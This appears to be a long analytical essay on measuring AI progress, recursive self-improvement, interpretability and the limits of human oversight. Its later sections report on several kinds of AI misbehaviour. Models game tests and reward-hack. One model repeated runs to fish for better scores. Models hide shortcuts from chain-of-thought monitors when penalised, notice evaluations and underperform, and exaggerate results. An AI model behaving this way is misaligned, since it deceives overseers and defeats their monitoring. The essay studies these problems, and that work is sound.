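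The rise is enormous, but an exam score is a poor measure of how fast AI is progressing. If most of the questions are about equally hard, a model that improves steadily will score close to zero for a long time, then climb quickly, then level off near the top. The steepness of that climb depends as much on how similar the questions are in difficulty as on how fast the model is improving.

Exams also stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. A later model could get almost the same marks whether it was slightly or vastly better than Astra.

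### Many tests on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, choosing the numbers so that the gap between ability and difficulty predicts the models' test scores as closely as possible. Epoch AI can then compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both, and can extend the scale with a harder test when models approach full marks on an old one.

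The latest trend on an index of this kind comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company. The main finding, as summarised in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, measured on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

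dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic reading of the same graph, with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and then a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. This matters for forecasts because a company can make a jump by building a bigger model without improving any faster afterwards. Outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. "Twice as fast" also means twice as many index points a year, and nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much ability as one lower down.

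### What drives the growth

Cotra describes a model's overall ability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses four times as much computing power and methods that get three times as much out of each calculation, the effect is like using twelve times the computing power with the old methods. Better methods also depend partly on computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models.

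Investors are paying for this progress. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). AI systems also do a growing share of the research, which METR thinks is probably the main reason for the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

Some of the acceleration may not last. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of it to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Progress was easier there than elsewhere. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of a company's computing power, the company could expand it much faster than its total computing power, but this is no longer possible once the share is large. Davidson also thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress,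 although progress has already sped up roughly twofold without being limited by one.

Computing power has physical limits. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The agency found that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip-packaging capacity were holding back growth (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and companies will not build all of them.

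A doubling by 2030 means growth of about 16 percent a year, far slower than the growth in time horizons. Computing power could still increase rapidly under this projection, because AI's share is growing faster than that and newer chips do more with each unit of electricity. But the projection suggests companies can't keep multiplying their data centres indefinitely. If construction slows, more of the progress will have to come from better chips and methods.

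### Whether the curves show general ability

The most common objection is that tests are tidier than real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, the half that most resembled real jobs. Those models are now old, but the problem remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index.

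METR accepts much of this criticism. It says that agents do worse on messy tasks and score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. It has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting points. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists and pessimists alike citing METR's chart as proof of their predictions, although the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely an AI takeover is.

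METR's reply works if real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor, because that would shift the dates without changing the trend. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and widening. Naam used Epoch's index to estimate the task length at which models should succeed 80 percent of the time, then compared the estimates with what OpenAI and Google have reported from inside their companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

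The 80 percent threshold makes the gap look especially large, because an agent can't reach it at a given task length if more than a fifth of the tasks of that length are impossible as stated. OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent seven months earlier. That is rapid improvement on real work, though still well short of the benchmark horizons.

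Exam questions may also leak into a model's training text, so that the model can remember an answer instead of working it out. As a precaution, METR keeps some of its tasks private, and the physics problems on which Astra did so well were unpublished. Neither measure prevents reward hacking. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours.

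Even when test questions are kept private, the tasks easiest to test are also the easiest to train on, because automatic benchmarks and reinforcement learning both work best when a computer can check the result. The curves therefore come mostly from the kind of work in which AI is improving fastest. METR's November update tried to correct for this with tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The growth is therefore much better established for programming, mathematics and hacking than for choosing what to work on or judging an argument. This is only partly reassuring about existential risk, because the better-established growth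 covers hacking and much of AI research.

Finally, exponential growth cannot continue forever. METR replies that an exponential fitted its original data much better than a straight line did, and that it has seen no sign of slowing. This supports the chart as a description of the past, but the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential, so the data cannot show when growth will slow. The trend would matter even if it lasted only a few more years. Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is a little over two years at the four-month pace and about four years at the seven-month pace. By then, METR's method would require paying skilled people to spend a year on each task.

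## AI that improves AI

Much of AI research is programming and running experiments with measurable results, the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest. If AI systems take over enough of this work, they could produce better AI, which would then do the research better. This process is called recursive self-improvement. If each round of gains comes faster than the last, it is called an intelligence explosion.

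A model normally helps to build its successor rather than rewriting itself. It writes training code, launches trial runs, looks for bugs and suggests changes to the training method. The changes that work go into the next large training run. AI companies already do part of their research this way, so the dispute is about how far the process will go and whether it will speed up.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

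I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. The machine it designed could design a better one still, and so on. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a thorough philosophical critique of the idea, quotes the passage.

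The argument shows that the machine would be a better designer than people are, but not that it could improve much on itself, because a better design may also be harder to improve. Even if every machine improves on the last, the gains could shrink. If the first successor is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, no machine in the series will ever be more than about 21 percent better than the original.

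In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished AI at the human level, AI more intelligent than any human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that the first will arrive before long, the second soon after it, and the third soon after the second, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents this. The last step assumes that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10 percent smarter can always design something 10 percent smarter again, the gains never shrink. Chalmers gives reasons for this assumption, but whether it holds depends on how much research improves with better researchers, which philosophy alone can't settle.

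Either version could start with an AI system that was excellent at AI research, even if it was much worse than people at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

### A simple model

Much of today's debate depends on one number, usually called *r*, which is how many times AI ability doubles when the total research effort ever put into AI doubles once. If AI supplied all the effort, AI that was twice as able would get through twice as much research in a month.

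For ability to double once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as fast, so the time needed changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All later doublings included |
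|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | about 41 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | no end |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | no end |

With *r* = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months. This is called hyperbolic growth. Nothing real can grow to infinity, so the model must fail before then, but we can't use it to work out when. With *r* = 1, growth is exponential, which is fast but does not count as an explosion because each doubling takes as long as the last. With *r* = 0.5, ten doublings would take more than a thousand years.

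Most of the speed-up comes late. With *r* = 2, the first three doublings take about 26 months, compared with 36 at a constant pace. The first ten take just under 40 months, compared with 120. For its first two years, an intelligence explosion might look like only a good run of results.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a central estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last, and if the first takes 12 months, the series ends after about nine years. At 3.6 it ends after two and a half years, and at 0.4 there is no explosion. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) got a value slightly below one for the chess program Stockfish. All these estimates rest on limited data about how quickly software improved as more people worked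 on it, and I expect much better data would change all of them.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending. By the 2000s, they won approval for fewer than one. Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity roughly every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept up that pace only by spending far more, because the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold.

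The chip figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they look. If productivity fell eighteen-fold while the pace stayed the same, effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity doubled about 21 times in the same period, so *r* is roughly 5, far above the threshold of one. If chips had been doing the research themselves, with the same returns, each doubling would have taken much less time than the one before. The model already includes falling research productivity, and an explosion depends on whether ability rises faster than the difficulty of the next step.

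Thorstad's better argument is that the growth has to last. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would reach infinity by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, *r* could be 2 today and fall below 1 once researchers have found the best training methods. Supporters of an explosion usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and nobody has shown that high returns would last long enough to produce them.

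This strong reply to Good and Chalmers is weaker against the argument for existential risk, because AI systems that start near the human level might need only a few doublings to outmatch the people trying to control them. With *r* = 2, six doublings take three years instead of six, and people would be no safer if growth then stopped.

It is also unclear what a doubling of ability means. Hardware that doubles in capacity every two years becomes about 33 million times more powerful in fifty years, but Thorstad reasonably asks what it would mean to call today's software 33 million times more intelligent. Researchers often avoid the problem by measuring effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. But effective compute can double without making a system twice as good at anything in particular, so an explosion in effective compute might produce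 a much more gradual rise in what AI can do.

### Experiments need computing power

Hiring a million brilliant researchers would not help much if they all had to wait for the same chips, because they have to test their ideas by training models.

Cotra uses a simple version of a standard economic formula to estimate how much this matters. It treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so that the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to

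√(labour × computing power)

Four times as much labour, with the same computing power, then yields only twice as many discoveries. If AI doubles in ability and the number of chips stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 2. Each doubling now takes less time than the last only if *r* is above 2. An *r* of exactly 2, which previously produced infinite growth in 41 months, now gives a steady doubling every 12 months.

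The formula may still be too generous, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If the two are needed together, like cooks and ovens, extra labour soon achieves nothing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which is true using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, labour could replace computing power fairly easily. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, the result reversed. It is hard to get a much firmer answer from so little data.

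People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that they can test many ideas on small models first. More efficient training methods also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. These replies are plausible, although small experiments are useful only if their results also hold for large models.

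Cotra also works backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Better methods account for only part of that improvement, so Cotra estimates that the discovery of such methods must have sped up two to three times. Squaring this gives a four- to nine-fold increase in effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold, equivalent to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every actual day.

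Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelvefold. But METR (2026), reviewing one of the company's risk reports in May, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at answering such questions. A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller effect. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep its coding agents. If that is the most they would give up, the agents multiply the value of the team's labour by about 1.7 based on the headcount answer and, using Cotra's formula, by about 1.4 based on the computing answer. The question was hypothetical and the companies are different, but the gap between 1.7 and 12 suggests that researchers' impressions are not very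 reliable.

### One slow step

Research has many stages, and speeding up most of them has a limited effect if one stays slow. If AI takes over a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

Suppose AI does 90 percent of the research work and people do the rest. If AI works ten times as fast as people, research as a whole goes about five times as fast. Even if AI were infinitely fast, research would go only ten times as fast, because people would still take as long as before to do their 10 percent.

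In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, and says computing power may also become more important. It divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. The company's researchers increased their use of agents for all of these between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

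A slow step does not have to stay slow, since AI may learn to do it or researchers may find a way around it. A tenfold speed-up would be alarming even without an intelligence explosion, because it would fit ten years of progress into one. The objection is most persuasive against the claim that progress will accelerate uncontrollably as soon as AI can write all the code, since someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

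### What researchers have measured

AI companies' use of AI in their own work is easy to measure but hard to interpret. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before it introduced its coding agent. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents was worth more than $600 at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. These figures measure activity, and a company can write more code without learning more. The spending figures also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

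Success on real tasks is more informative. OpenAI's November report showed agents' success rate without human help doubling to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and rising from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours between March and October. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. If researchers had learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. The figures are also estimates, since people did not check every task. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether the agents succeeded, and left out unclear results.

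Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave each person eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on one task with a clear measure of success. It compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

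In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested something closer to what Good had in mind. They asked two models to invent a new training method on their own, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying older techniques, achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both had repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably read the original paper did better but still fell short, so having the right idea was not enough.

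The experiment covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye expect rapid improvement. Still, it is the best evidence that AI can't yet do the whole job. It also suggests that counts of code and experiments leave out the time people spend checking the work of an agent that exaggerates its results.

METR tried to measure the effect of all this on Anthropic's progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on the company's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that month. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

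The growth rate was measured, but identifying its cause takes judgement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it so as not to help competitors.

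Mowshowitz also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts against the objections about computing power and slow steps, but only up to the present speed. The analysis of individual bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. The result also surprised well-informed people such as Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

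A doubling of the pace could be a one-time gain, after which progress continues at the new speed, or the start of an intelligence explosion, in which the speed keeps rising. One year of data is consistent with both. Cotra thinks compounding is the default, and that a simple extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra also points out that because ideas keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. If the pace doubles again by late 2027 without a matching increase in computing power, an intelligence explosion will look much more likely.

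### What the companies say

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Amodei gave no figures, so this is a judgement, though by someone with access to data that outsiders lack. METR's later measurement supports the claim that progress sped up at Anthropic, but does not establish that the change began in the summer.

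Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company measured a steady rise in its internal index of AI ability. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company judged to be the result of more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is compatible with Anthropic's 80 percent, since a person can direct a change without typing any of it.

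A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Things may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been using the term loosely for any help from AI. Without new figures, the October measurement is the better evidence.

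Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a doubling of the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much, where automation is a plausible cause. In its share sale documents, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Amodei has since called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

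According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor is possible but "not inevitable". OpenAI is aiming for something close to it. In September the company said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements and its own definition of an intern. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

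## Systems that people cannot understand or check

The second premise of the argument is that people will not be able to understand or check advanced AI well enough, and OpenAI has warned that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. "Exceeding human understanding" can mean that nobody knows how a system works inside, that nobody can judge whether its output is right, or that nobody can predict what it will do. These problems often occur together, but they can also occur separately. For example, a mathematician can sometimes verify an answer from a machine that nobody understands, and an engineer who wrote every line of a chess program still can't predict its next move.

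Each of these problems weakens developers' control over a model. If they can't read its internal workings, they have to infer any unintended aim from its behaviour, and when it behaves badly they may train away the behaviour without removing the aim that caused it. If they can't judge its output, they can't correct it, and their mistakes also feed back into training. When graders reward answers that only look right, the model gets better at producing them. If developers can't predict what a model will do, they have to decide whether to release it, and what to connect it to, based on tests that may have missed an important failure.

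### Why nobody can read a trained network off the page

A program that calculates income tax contains a line for every rule. If it gives a wrong answer, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it. A neural network, the type of program behind today's language models, has no such lines, because its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which training sets by small corrections. Each neuron, the network's basic unit, uses weights to combine the numbers it receives into a single number, which it passes on. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know this arithmetic exactly but don't know why it results in the behaviour they see. They therefore have trouble diagnosing a failure, fixing it, or certifying that a model is safe.

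Early attempts to understand networks by finding out what makes each neuron fire had discouraging results. One neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not a natural unit for people to study. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so that every neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers responded by training a second network to separate the concepts in the first, but what they learn from studying the second network describes only an approximation of the original model.

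### Whether the neurons are readable after all

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the most famous example of superposition. The essay estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

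On this account, much of the apparent confusion comes from how neurons grow during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

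Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied another open model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they silenced the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in the main part they studied, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also gave an AI judge a written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The judge was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. The description "fires on Colorado" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a cake recipe, but that doesn't show it could distinguish Denver from Salt Lake City.

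Anthropic's work supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the output. One neuron fires on two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds the word "John" to the output for both. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. The study also found that a fact is usually spread across many neurons, but that most of these represent something related to it. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that a computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with the second networks.

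This is real progress, but it is compatible with Amodei's admission that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models, because labelling each part does not explain what the parts do together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) so that its predictions stay almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model of Google's Gemma 3 family to about 286,000 in the largest. At the latter rate, an answer of a thousand tokens involves about 286 million separate firings. No person could read through them all, even if every one were perfectly labelled, so people would need AI to do it.

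The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. The biggest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so 2 to 4 percent is roughly 27,000 to 53,000 neurons. An unintended aim could depend on some of those, or on a combination of neurons that each seem harmless on their own. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

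More generally, interpretability methods can find meaning where there is none. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. They point to similar results in AI, where several popular methods give plausible explanations of networks that contain only random numbers and have learned nothing. Researchers can guard against this by switching neurons off and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, as Shone and Dunlap did. This is much better evidence than a convincing label, although Méloux and colleagues warn that even such experiments can mislead.

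Interpretability can now help people investigate a suspicion about a model, but nobody can yet use it to certify that a model has no unintended aims. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models, though neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained for the purpose. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most of these appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asked the model questions could easily have missed that.

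### Judging work that nobody can follow

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Mathematicians can still accept the result because the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it with proof checkers. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the core of such a checker is short enough for experts to inspect, and others can write a second one independently.

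This is close to ideal for control, since people can rely on the result without trusting the machine. But it works only where someone can write down exactly what counts as success. A government that asks for a plan to prevent a bank run can't do that, and may not learn for years whether the plan was good. Software falls between these cases. A programmer can state that a program must sort a list of names and then prove that it does, but the proof won't rule out that the program also sends a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the programmer thought to forbid it.

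Experts can misjudge superhuman work even in favourable conditions. The physicists behind TheoPhysEval marked correct AI answers wrong, but they could recheck their own calculations. Experts judging an AI's advice on military strategy or the safety of a new AI model may have no calculation to recheck.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is a small example of what happens when AI makes results much easier to produce. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observed in August that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major conferences, was becoming more common. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, authors can now make progress on important open problems without understanding them. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 papers. The organisers expected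 1,200 to 1,600 or more for 2027, and the STOC list shows 1,665. If three of the programme committee's 99 members had to read each paper, the load would have risen from about 24 papers per member to about 50.

The organisers responded by limiting authors to five papers each and making submissions public, with the authors' names on them. Each paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) says the video makes it more work to submit a paper generated from a few prompts.

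These rules are mainly a response to volume and to mediocre papers, so they are not evidence that AI has surpassed the best reviewers. They are evidence that experts are running short of time to check work in a field where claims are unusually precise. The committee also lets reviewers use AI to help verify results, but expects them to judge the work themselves. Any organisation whose AI agents produce work faster than its staff can read it will face the same choice between slowing the agents down, checking less, and letting AI do some of the checking, as OpenAI already has with its research agents.

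### Why good behaviour in tests may not last

Developers who can't understand a model's internal workings or check all its work can still test how it behaves before release, but tests cover far fewer cases than real use. If a developer runs a model 10,000 times and sees no dangerous behavior, they can rule out failure rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence. At a rate just under that limit, a model used 100 million times a day would fail nearly 30,000 times daily.

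A model can also give different answers to the same question, because the software around it usually picks each word partly at random. Google DeepMind built a test called Humanity's First Exam to measure how many easy questions models get right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4 percent, which means it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. Asking each question only once would have overstated its reliability.

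The calculation about 10,000 runs also assumes that the test resembles real use, which it may not. An AI agent working in a company encounters real passwords, years of old files and colleagues who contradict each other, and few test environments include all of these. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test conditions and reduced the exhaust fumes. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn something similar without anyone intending it if training rewards good behaviour only in situations that look like tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether its model notices tests and deliberately underperforms in them.

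### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer or act. Developers use other AI systems to scan this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training normally rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning may contain things that the model would be penalised for putting in its answer, such as a plan to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

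Monitoring a model's reasoning stops working if training puts pressure on that reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in *CoT Monitoring* that when they penalised suspicious reasoning too strongly, models kept cheating but no longer wrote about it. In October 2026 Google reported a similar mistake, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's notes. To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this mistake as an example of why the company avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

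*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further figures from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The training favoured reasoning that left the shortcuts out, which can happen without the model wanting to deceive anyone.

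Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic similar to Google's. It affected around 8 percent of training episodes for the Claude Mythos Preview model and was at least the company's second such error.

Newer designs may also need written reasoning less. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its work internally before it writes anything. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* reports that the model can do much more than its predecessor without written reasoning, and has more control over the reasoning it does write. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", although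 this remains OpenAI's main bet. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents tests to track the decline, which should at least give developers some warning.

### Things people use without understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it works, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthetics. Long experience of what something does can make up for not knowing how it works. This is a good objection to the concern that people don't understand AI systems, at least for most present uses, because a chatbot that gets a recipe wrong does little harm and people soon learn where it is unreliable.

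A good track record is weaker evidence of safety for the AI systems in the existential argument than for a drug such as aspirin. The aspirin sold in pharmacies is the same drug that was tested in trials, whereas AI companies release new models every few months, and one model's good record is only limited evidence about the next. An AI system could also respond to being tested, which aspirin cannot do. Learning from experience also requires that people survive the early mistakes and can still correct them.

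Employees are a closer comparison, since managers trust them without being able to read their minds. But managers are human too, so they know roughly what people want. Employees also differ from one another. If one accountant is willing to commit fraud, the others probably aren't, whereas a thousand copies of a model may all fail in the same way at the same time.

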